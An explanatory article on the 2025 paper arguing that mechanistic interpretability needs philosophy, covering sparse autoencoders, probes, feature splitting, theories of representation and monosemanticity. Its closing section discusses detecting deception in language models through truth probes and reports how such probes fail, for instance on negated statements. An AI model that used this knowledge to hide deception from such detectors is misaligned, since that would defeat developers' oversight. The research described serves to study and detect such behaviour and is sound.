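# "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy": the 2025 position paper and philosophers' calls to engage with interpretability

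## Earlier calls to bring philosophy into AI interpretability, up to May 2025

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and processes that produce it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and seven colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of Copenhagen, argued that this work needs philosophy as an ongoing partner. By then, philosophers had already made several proposals for the field, and MI researchers had begun to include philosophical questions in their own lists of unsolved problems.

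### The tools of the field

A neural network turns text or an image into an answer through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input goes in as numbers, and each layer of units combines the numbers from the layer before. The multipliers at each step, called weights, come from automated training on large amounts of data. Nobody writes down how the network should do its task, and a developer can look up every weight and still not know how the network does it.

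*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers in the field, divides the work of reverse engineering a network into three steps: split it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Individual units, or neurons, are poor candidates for these parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

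Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units at once. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, is one example. Its state at a middle layer consists of roughly 10,000 numbers for each word or piece of a word, according to the philosopher David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These numbers, called activations, can be treated as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Researchers usually take a feature, the supposed basic unit of the network's computation, to be a direction in that space. Anthropic's researchers found one direction that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture showed it.

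A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with far more subjects than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network gets round the limit by using directions that are almost at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this packing. An SAE is a small two-layer network that rewrites a set of activations *x* as a weighted sum:

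*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction, and each *a* is how strongly that direction is present. There are many more directions than dimensions, and training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. The most powerful SAE in the Claude study had 34 million directions, with around 100 active at once. Just under half of them seemed interpretable, though Claude did the interpreting.

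A probe, by contrast, starts with a concept the researcher has already chosen, such as the bridge. The researcher collects activations from texts about the bridge and from texts about other things, then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the bridge, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers need to intervene by deliberately changing the internals. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the bridge direction, Claude started talking obsessively about the bridge. Chalmers adds that other bridges can activate the feature too, so even this famous label is approximate.

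### Mechanisms and regularities

In philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and how they produce it. Williams and colleagues contrast this with a description of regularities. For example, someone might notice that Claude mentions the bridge more often when a prompt mentions San Francisco. That would help predict the output, but it wouldn't explain what happens inside the model. A mechanistic explanation would identify the components that put the bridge direction into the activations, the later components that respond to it, and the steps from there to the output. This is useful in practice because someone who knows the parts also knows what to change. By this standard, the Golden Gate result is only a fragment of a mechanism, because it identifies one part and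 its effect but not the steps in between.

### Borrowing from the life sciences

The general argument that scientists should work with philosophers predates the debate about MI. In 2019, Laplane, Mantovani and colleagues wrote in *Why science needs philosophy* that philosophy can help a science by clarifying concepts, criticising assumptions and methods, helping to formulate new concepts and theories, and fostering dialogue between sciences or between science and society.

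Their example of the first is the stem cell. Laplane, a philosopher of biology, had asked what kind of property "stemness" is and found four answers in the scientific literature. It may be categorical, meaning that it belongs to the cell whatever its surroundings, as atomic mass belongs to an element (a comparison from *Philosophy of Biology*, an article on classifying stem cells). It may be dispositional, meaning that it is intrinsic to the cell but controlled by the surroundings. It may be relational, meaning that the surroundings can confer it on cells that lacked it. Or it may be systemic, meaning that the whole population of cells maintains it. The difference matters for treating cancers that contain stem cells. A drug that kills those cells ought to work if their stemness is categorical. If it is relational, the surroundings can turn other cells into replacements, so treatment must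 also act on the surroundings. Laplane and colleagues report that the framework led researchers to investigate therapies that combine both approaches with a treatment aimed at the immune system.

This is among the best examples an advocate of philosophy could hope for, since a conceptual distinction changed what experimenters tried. But advocates picked it, from the work of one of their own. In *Biology Needs Philosophy, But What Philosophy?*, DiFrisco and Orzack (2026) are sympathetic to the cause but still judge philosophy's potential contribution to biology "largely unrealized". They blame biologists' unawareness of what philosophy offers, most philosophers' lack of biological expertise, and norms within philosophy that make much of its output irrelevant to biologists. Philosophy can have a few striking successes in a science and still make little difference to it overall, so success stories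 from AI call for the same caution.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook, two philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, also turned to the life sciences, in their case for research methods. They thought most work on explaining AI was piecemeal, in that researchers developed a method, identified a setting where someone needed an explanation, and matched one to the other. For instance, a popular method called LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's decision to show which features of the input counted most. That may be all a particular user needs, but it doesn't explain how the system works as a whole, so it gives little basis for predicting what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs.

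They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the label correctly identifies the decisive part of the picture, but it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label. The explanation came from a systematic study of the model's internals, which found neurons that respond to both images and text.

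Kästner and Crook recommend a coordinated programme of the kind biologists run. Researchers break a capacity down into sub-functions, locate each in some part of the system, manipulate the parts, and check the result against rival explanations. Their main example is a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues, published in the online journal *Distill*. Olah's team sorted the neurons of the early layers into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections back to the input from neurons that seemed to detect curves. They found that simple edge filters feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into curve detectors. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few English sentences. To test the rival hypothesis that the neurons recognised a limited set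 of curved objects, the team used artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves regardless of fill and colour. Finally, one of the team set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the supposed design, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

The study supports the strategy well. It is weaker evidence that MI needs philosophers because, as Kästner and Crook note, Olah's team had adopted the methods of the life sciences before the two philosophers wrote about them. The study also covers only five early layers of an image classifier. Kästner and Crook respond to the worry that the strategy can't scale to a language model with 175 billion parameters by arguing that patterns recur within a network, so nobody has to examine every parameter, and that researchers can automate part of the work. They accept that the approach is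 resource-intensive and that researchers can only find out how far a given network can be broken down into parts by trying.

### From concepts to beliefs and goals

In January 2025, Chalmers argued that interpretability researchers need to find more than concepts. Tools such as SAEs mostly find concepts like the Golden Gate Bridge, Rwanda and sadness. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and the list of active concepts would be the same. To tell these apart, researchers need to find propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false. They also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition. A system might represent that members of some group are often denied loans because this happens in its model of the world, or because it has this as a goal. Philosophers call stances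 towards propositions, such as belief and desire, propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the project of finding them in AI systems propositional interpretability.

Chalmers sets the field a challenge he calls thought logging, which is to build a second system that uses facts about an AI system, such as its weights, activations and relevant environment, to list its attitudes over time. His toy log for a chess player contains the goal of winning, a judgement held with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is impossible because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. The idea comes from the problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974 of working out what a person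 believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about that person.

Each existing tool does only part of what is needed. An SAE can find things that nobody thought to look for, but these are mostly concepts. Probes can identify propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that a probe could detect from its activations whether, say, square e4 held a black piece. When they altered the activations to correspond to a white piece there, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. But each proposition needs its own probe, and training one requires knowing the right answers in advance, which is easy for a board game and hard for most other things. Neither tool offers an obvious way to find goals. Some models write out their reasoning in sentences before answering, but these sentences are often an inaccurate guide to what happens inside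 the model.

Philosophy's role in this programme is to supply theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers identifies two main ideas in these theories. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, an idea that probing implicitly relies on. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, which researchers can test with interventions. He thinks neither is sufficient alone, because information accounts well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts like democracy, and use often doesn't settle what a state represents. Philosophers would therefore be giving MI an unfinished theory, which Chalmers expects AI to help test. He thinks the programme will take decades.

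Chalmers avoids the objection that AI systems have no minds, and hence no beliefs to log, by using a broader notion that he calls generalised propositional attitudes. Even a thermostat has these, because it represents the current temperature and has a target. This avoids a long dispute about machine minds, but the broader notion's value then depends on whether logs of such states help anyone predict and explain what a system does, and nobody had built a thought logger that could show this.

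### Explanations inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi took up the more basic question of what counts as an MI explanation and set four conditions for one.

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the neural network itself. It leaves out the surrounding software, such as the procedure for choosing the next word or the tools that the system can call on.
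- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities inside the model. A rule of thumb that gives good predictions by way of convenient fictions doesn't qualify.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows a continuous chain of causes from start to finish. A correlation (ice cream sales rise with the temperature) fails this test, and so does an appeal to purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) or to a general law.
- **Falsifiable.** It yields predictions that a test could prove wrong, as the pair's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out.

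The definition rests on a claim that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. The argument is that a network that performs well on data it has never seen must have picked up some structure in its training data, much as the equation for a pendulum replaces a long table of positions. That structure is now part of the internal computations that produce the network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. For example, a person might do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, with ordinary carrying. A small network that Sharkey and colleagues mention had instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. An account of that network in terms of carrying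 could predict every answer correctly and still be false.

The standard is useful whether or not one accepts the claim behind it. A clock's gears produce the position of its hands, but many people would say there is no explanation until somebody describes the gears. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on a philosophical tradition in which explanations are real things in the world, so they mean the claim almost literally. They acknowledge that how precise a good explanation must be depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it, and that MI would largely fail if a network relied on concepts no human could grasp, which they accept is possible. They call the opposite assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but do not argue that it is true.

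The definition's limits on the field are also contestable. It is meant to separate MI from concept-based interpretability, in which researchers choose a concept and then look for it in the network, but Sharkey and colleagues treat that as one of the two main approaches within MI. The definition also excludes written reasoning as a matter for system-level explanation, though Chalmers considers it a candidate for thought logging.

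### Questions from within the field

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research contributed to *Open Problems*, which appeared in the same month as Chalmers's draft. *Open Problems* concedes that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, although SAEs are designed to find features. SAEs also had practical problems. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million directions, the model's performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The directions an SAE finds also depend on its training data, which is a problem if they are supposed to be the network's basic units. SAEs trained on general text tended to lack a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat data had it.

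In a section on social and philosophical problems, Sharkey and colleagues say that the field lacks good answers about which goals to pursue, how to judge success and how to define interpretability. They add that the ambition to uncover the "true essence" of what happens inside a model deserves philosophical inquiry. This invitation to philosophy is limited, because they also think the field can progress without firm foundations, since "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful", and they look for better foundations mostly in mathematical theories of why networks generalise. The Copenhagen group drew its three case studies from this review: how to divide a network into parts, what its features are, and how to detect deception from the network's internals.

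Different evidence would count for or against each of the three earlier proposals about AI. Kästner and Crook propose a research strategy, which would fail if large networks couldn't be divided into parts that people can study. Chalmers proposes a new target for research, and this proposal depends on whether anyone can infer beliefs and goals from active concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition of the field. No experiment could refute a definition, and its worth depends on whether researchers who adopt it reject bad explanations they would otherwise have accepted.

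## The June 2025 paper on explanation and representation

Iwan Williams, the first author of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, is a philosopher who works mainly on representation in biological minds and brains. His co-authors are Ninell Oldenburg, Ruchira Dhar, Joshua Hatherley, Constanza Fierro, Nina Rajcic, Sandrine Schiller, Filippos Stamatiou and Anders Søgaard. They argue that philosophy can clarify the concepts of mechanistic interpretability (MI), refine its methods and help researchers address the ethical questions raised by interpreting AI systems. The conclusion of the latest version, dated 20 November 2026, adds that meaningful progress in MI often depends on handling concepts like explanation and representation carefully. This is a stronger claim than saying philosophy is useful, though it could be true even if MI researchers handled those concepts carefully themselves.

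Williams and colleagues argue by example, matching each of their three open problems with philosophical work that might clarify the question, improve the experiments or suggest new ones.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Williams and colleagues reject the common contrast between mechanistic study, which looks inside a network, and behavioural study, which looks only at inputs and outputs. A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and in MI the phenomenon is usually something the model does, such as refusing a request, so someone who misdescribes the behaviour will look for the wrong mechanism.

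Behaviour also helps researchers find the parts, and the 2026 text gives it a fuller role than the June 2025 text did. Harding (2023) gives a made-up example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might guess that BERT has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. If so, BERT should accept the sentence when a word that can only be a noun replaces "waltzes", so the researcher can test the guess by observing more behaviour. To confirm it, the researcher has to find the internal state that carries the part of speech, change it, and measure BERT's behaviour again.

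Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, as with modular addition, so behaviour alone can't always show which method a network uses. Friedman and Duede (2026) still argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that behaviour should be the foundation of interpretability.

### Dogs, poodles and terriers

Many MI researchers have hoped that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, and that a large enough SAE would find it. Feature splitting makes this harder to believe. Suppose a small SAE has a direction for dogs. A larger SAE trained on the same activations may instead have separate directions for poodles, terriers and greyhounds, and a still larger one might have several directions for poodles. It is not obvious which SAE has found the network's real features.

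Williams and colleagues think there may be no single right answer. They draw on explanatory pluralism, the view that different explanatory aims can require different models of the same system, none of them uniquely correct. The dog direction may be enough to explain why a model calls an animal a pet, but a researcher needs the directions for individual breeds to explain why it recommends regular clipping for one dog and not for another. If they are right, feature splitting is not necessarily a defect, and researchers should choose the size of an SAE to suit their question.

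In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a single correct set of units. They moved directions from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some carried the same information as directions already there, but others added information the smaller SAE had missed. They then trained another SAE on the directions of an existing one, and it split a direction for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So small SAEs leave out information, and large ones don't find basic units either. This fits pluralism well, although it took an experiment by MI researchers to show it.

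The idea that a system has several levels also gives Williams and colleagues a reply to critics of MI as a whole. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that MI is reductionist. AI models are complex systems, which scientists rarely explain from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, the model probably wouldn't have needed to be so large. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplifies or suppresses them.

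The reply is that mechanistic explanation need not be reductionist. In philosophy of science, mechanisms have levels. The heart is part of the circulatory system and is itself made of muscle cells, but someone can explain circulation by describing the heart as a pump without mentioning the cells. Likewise, the parts in an explanation of a neural network can be large patterns of activity. Representation engineering looks like a kind of MI on this definition, since it finds something inside the model, changes it and observes the effect.

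I would not want to rest MI's defence on this reply, a sceptic could say, because Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from MI's results.

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that Google DeepMind deprioritized SAEs in March 2025, after the SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An earlier DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task, and these did less well when the task's format changed slightly. A better definition of mechanism would not change these results. Unusual cases are a problem at every level, so they also affect the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

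### When explanations conflict

Pluralism works for dogs and poodles because both descriptions can be true at once, but SAEs of different sizes don't always give descriptions that fit together this well. David Chanin and colleagues found in *A is for Absorption* (2025) that a general direction can fail to respond to some of the things it should cover because a more specific direction responds to them instead. In the dog example, the dog direction would respond to terriers and greyhounds but not to poodles. This happens because training rewards an SAE for using few directions at once, and if the poodle direction already includes the dog component, the SAE can represent a poodle without also using the dog direction.

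*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem with small SAEs. If an SAE has fewer directions than there are underlying features, and some of those features tend to occur together, it mixes parts of them into one direction. A dog direction might then contain a bit of "lead" or "park". Chanin and colleagues think both conditions almost certainly hold in language models. A mixed direction like this misrepresents the network, whatever the researcher wants to explain.

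Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts between explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They designed their study to rule out explanatory pluralism as a way of reconciling the results. All the explanations they compared had the same aim, to explain how one trained network computes one function, and within each search all had to meet the same criteria.

The paper's main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. A mechanistic explanation should identify which method the network uses and locate each step in the network.

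The team tried two common strategies. In the first, they searched every possible sub-network, or circuit, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activations in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 possible interpretations per circuit. In the second, they started with two candidate methods for computing XOR and looked for groups of units that could carry out each step. A group passed if changing its state affected the output exactly as changing that step would affect the method's answer. Both methods fit the network, in a total of 159 different placements.

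One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because choices about how to interpret its units' activations multiply across the circuit. For example, a unit's activation might be low when both inputs are false, medium when one is true and high when both are. The unit computes OR if medium counts as "on", but AND if medium counts as "off".

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with methods. These networks are still tiny. Training them on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, and a language model has to do far more than four functions, which may leave less room for alternative explanations. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers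 of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

Some of these conflicts may not be real. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if the explanations place the same method in different parts of the network. But a network could contain spare copies of a method, in which case both explanations would be correct but incomplete. "This unit computes *and*" and "this unit computes *or*" are much harder to reconcile because they are answers to the same question at the same level, and pluralism as Williams and colleagues use it doesn't help reconcile them.

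A pluralist could instead say that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously, but control can require more than one adequate explanation, because anyone who wants to disable a computation needs to know about every spare copy of it. They also consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to give a causal reason for ignoring whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, and accept that a unique explanation may not be achievable. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

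### What a feature is

MI researchers use the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for the things they represent. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge feature", for example, is a direction in Claude's activation space that represents the bridge. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a 2024 blog post, Iwan Williams collected examples of both uses from two of the field's best-known papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which places features inside the network, but they also wrote about neurons that recognise dog-related features such as heads, which are in the image.

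Philosophers call an internal state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. In the Claude example, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. Researchers can be wrong about either. They might have the wrong vehicle if Claude also stores information about the bridge in other directions. They could check by removing this direction and seeing whether Claude can still answer questions about the bridge. If the direction represents famous suspension bridges instead, they might have the wrong content, which they could check by giving Claude texts about other bridges.

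The distinction is easy to adopt, but it doesn't remove every ambiguity. One reader of the post replied that there is a subtler confusion between features identified by their local statistics and features identified by their effect on the whole computation. SAEs find the first kind, but those features aren't guaranteed to be of the second kind as well. Williams and colleagues add that philosophers were discussing how to identify vehicles in neural networks as early as 1993, and that this discussion in many ways anticipated the debate about whether features are directions. This shows that the philosophers' work was relevant, but not that MI researchers needed it to reach the same question.

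### Harding's tests

Researchers also need to know when a vehicle has a particular content. Harding took three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turned them into experiments. She divides a model at some layer, so that the earlier layers turn an input into an activation *h* and the later layers turn *h* into an output. The activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet these conditions:

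- Information: the activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property well on new inputs is enough to show this.
- Use: the model uses this information to do its task. To test this, a researcher reduces the information about the property and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the output gets worse, the model was using it.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. To test for a particular error, a researcher corrects the activation. If BERT took "waltzes" for a verb, changing the activation to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

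The test of use is the hardest to carry out, because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding's solution is to use a set of plausible probes as stand-ins for them. Let *g*(*h*) be the probabilities that a probe gives to the possible parts of speech, and let *a* be the intervention. Then for every successful probe in the set, the intervention must satisfy

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*))

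where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In words, each probe must become less sure of the part of speech. Meanwhile, probes for all other properties must give almost the same answers as before.

Harding uses this to criticise a technique called iterative null space projection. A researcher trains a linear probe for a property, removes the part of the activations that the probe relies on, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe works. If the model then does badly, the researcher might conclude that it had been using the property. Harding's first objection is that later layers may read information in non-linear ways, and non-linear probes can still recover the property after the procedure.

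Harding also objects that the procedure can damage information about other properties. The directions that carry one property can overlap with those that carry another, and some overlap is certain when there are more properties than dimensions, as is the case in language models according to the superposition hypothesis. The procedure also removes more than it needs to, because it reduces the probe to chance when the test only requires lower confidence. The model might therefore fail because it has lost other information. Harding still considers the technique useful as a rough test.

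This is the most convincing example in the paper's first two case studies, because a philosophical account of representation led to a specific reason to distrust an experiment. However, the full test can't be fully carried out, since nobody can train a probe for every other property, and Harding leaves open which probes are plausible stand-ins. If two properties nearly always occur together, she accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the model represents.

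Philosophers also disagree about the conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions apply only relative to a task, so the claims they yield about what a model represents are less general and explain less. It also rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. But researchers often want to explain a model's errors, and Harding's test for misrepresentation is useful for that whether or not it belongs in a definition of representation.

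### Information and resemblance

Harding's conditions start from information, as many philosophical theories of content do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein use the standard example of smoke, which carries information about fire. Such theories have difficulty accounting for error. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state can't carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one, so a theory that equated representation with information would leave no room for false representations. A looser notion based on correlation allows for errors but makes them hard to identify. For example, when another bridge activates Claude's Golden Gate direction, Claude may be misrepresenting that bridge, or the direction may correctly represent a broader category.

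Williams and colleagues point to a different family of theories, based on structural correspondence. A map represents a city because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places in the city. Similarly, a model might represent geography because the relations between its activations for different cities match the relations between the cities themselves. This could be true even if no single direction correlated with "Paris". Researchers could also test this theory differently, by moving the activation for one city relative to the others and checking whether the model's answers about distances change to match.

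Resemblance also has a problem, because a researcher with enough freedom in matching one set of points to another can find some correspondence almost anywhere. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows both correlation and correspondence, provided that the system can exploit the relation in performing a task. This returns to Harding's condition of use. MI researchers can therefore test for use without first choosing between the two families of theory, but they still need a theory to decide what content to assign. As Chalmers noted, the contents may also include whole propositions.

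### What "monosemantic" means

Researchers who look for features usually want them to be monosemantic, with one meaning each. Ayonrinde and Millière (2026), in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, identify five criteria that researchers use. A unit may count as monosemantic if it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, behaves in a way that fits a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller components. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A dog direction that misses poodles still responds to a coherent set of inputs, but it doesn't reliably detect dogs. A direction that detects every dog may still split into components for different breeds.

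Ayonrinde and Millière argue that only two criteria define monosemanticity. A unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. They treat the other criteria as either inconclusive evidence or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. The second criterion allows pluralism, because a direction that represents dogs can be monosemantic in an explanation of how a model tells pets from livestock, even if an explanation of the model's grooming advice needs to distinguish breeds.

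Some researchers are still looking for basic units. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that more stable units tend to be more monosemantic, with a correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE. This is evidence against any pluralism that treats all decompositions as equally good. But the study defines monosemanticity as a reliable match between a unit's activation and a particular pattern of meaning. Ayonrinde and Millière's account also requires the unit to correspond to a single variable that matters in the model's computation.

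## The paper's third case: deception, belief and ethics

Developers want to know when a model is deceiving them, and they can't rely on asking it. One hope is that MI could detect deception from the model's internal states instead. Williams and colleagues chose deception as their third case because anyone building such a detector must first decide what it should detect.

### What lying and deception require

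Williams and colleagues use the standard definition of deceiving someone, which is intentionally causing them to form a false belief. Lying is stating something false to someone without believing it to be true. People can deceive without lying, for example by feinting in football or leaving something out of a conversation. They can also say false things without lying, as in a joke, a novel or an honest mistake. Someone who misleads another person by accident hasn't deceived them.

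Deceiving requires intentions, while lying requires beliefs and the ability to make statements. Making a statement takes more than producing a sentence, because the speaker also commits to its truth. On some accounts, a liar must also intend to deceive. It is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have any of these capacities.

One response is to weaken the definition and count a model as deceptive if it keeps giving answers that users predictably misunderstand, whatever happens inside it. Williams and colleagues reply that this undercuts the plan to detect deception from internal states. Researchers could then find deception by studying outputs and their effects on users. Internal states might still be useful as a warning sign, for instance on questions where nobody can check the answer. But the weaker definition doesn't distinguish a model that misleads people on purpose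 from one that has its facts wrong, and developers would probably need to fix these problems differently.

Williams and colleagues would rather look for states in the model that are beliefs and intentions, or that work much like them. In the studies they discuss, researchers looked for beliefs.

### Reading truth from activations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping entries in a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They fed the sentences to two models with about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 2-7b, and trained probes to tell true from false. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83%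 for LLaMA 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing.

Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Yet the cause they give for models' falsehoods is closer to a slip than a lie. A model writes one word at a time, so it may begin "Pluto is the smallest" because those words are a plausible start, then have no easy way to finish the sentence correctly. The probes also did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written, with a best accuracy of 64%, or 71% after the researchers raised the threshold for calling a sentence true.

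Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to find truth without any labels. Their method pairs a statement *x*⁺ with its negation *x*⁻ and trains a probe *p* to give each a number between 0 and 1 that makes this sum as small as possible:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The left-hand term penalises the probe if the two numbers don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term stops it from outputting 0.5 every time. The formula doesn't depend on which statement is true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports that accuracy was often above 80%, but only 62% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same general design as ChatGPT.

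### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann are philosophers, and they say in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper, that they are not machine-learning people. They nevertheless rebuilt both methods for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, using code and data that Azaria and Mitchell shared. They then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negation was a natural place to start because formal theories of belief cover a proposition and its negation together.

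The table shows how often the probes were right, with ranges across three layers of the model.

| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The extra training included the plain versions of the test statements, along with negated statements from the other topic, but the probes still did barely better than chance. They had detected some feature of the activations that correlated with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

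Burns and colleagues' method scored between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe had separated sentences containing "not" from those without it, a distinction that satisfies the formula almost perfectly but has nothing to do with truth.

Better training data might fix the trouble with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that deeper problems would remain. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is clear, so a probe might detect "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" and still get every test sentence right. Training without labels doesn't solve this, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the formula just as well. The probability that a statement has that property and the probability that it doesn't also add up to 1.

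A probe could also track the truth without reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle who is always wrong about share prices, so anyone can make accurate forecasts by reversing his advice. Those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A state counts as a belief only if the system itself uses it, which is also one of Harding's conditions for representation.

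None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think a system trained only to predict words could still have them, and that critics who deny this confuse a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth because it helps them reproduce. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a very small model. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training data, and false ones near false ones, learning the difference helps the model predict the text.

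### Changing what a model treats as true

Williams and colleagues write that the next study, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), was partly a response to these criticisms. The paper's text supports this account. In their introduction, Marks and Tegmark cite the failure on negated statements as a reason to doubt earlier probes. They credit Levinstein and Herrmann with the idea of making new datasets by negating and combining statements, and they took one dataset from the two philosophers' online repository.

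The new data helped explain the failure. In one model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction that did so for negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents truth along one direction and something else along another, such as how closely it associates a city with a country. This association correlates with truth in plain statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated ones like "Paris is not in France", so a probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two up. Training on both kinds of statement improved the probes. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers distinguished correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones more than 95% of the time.

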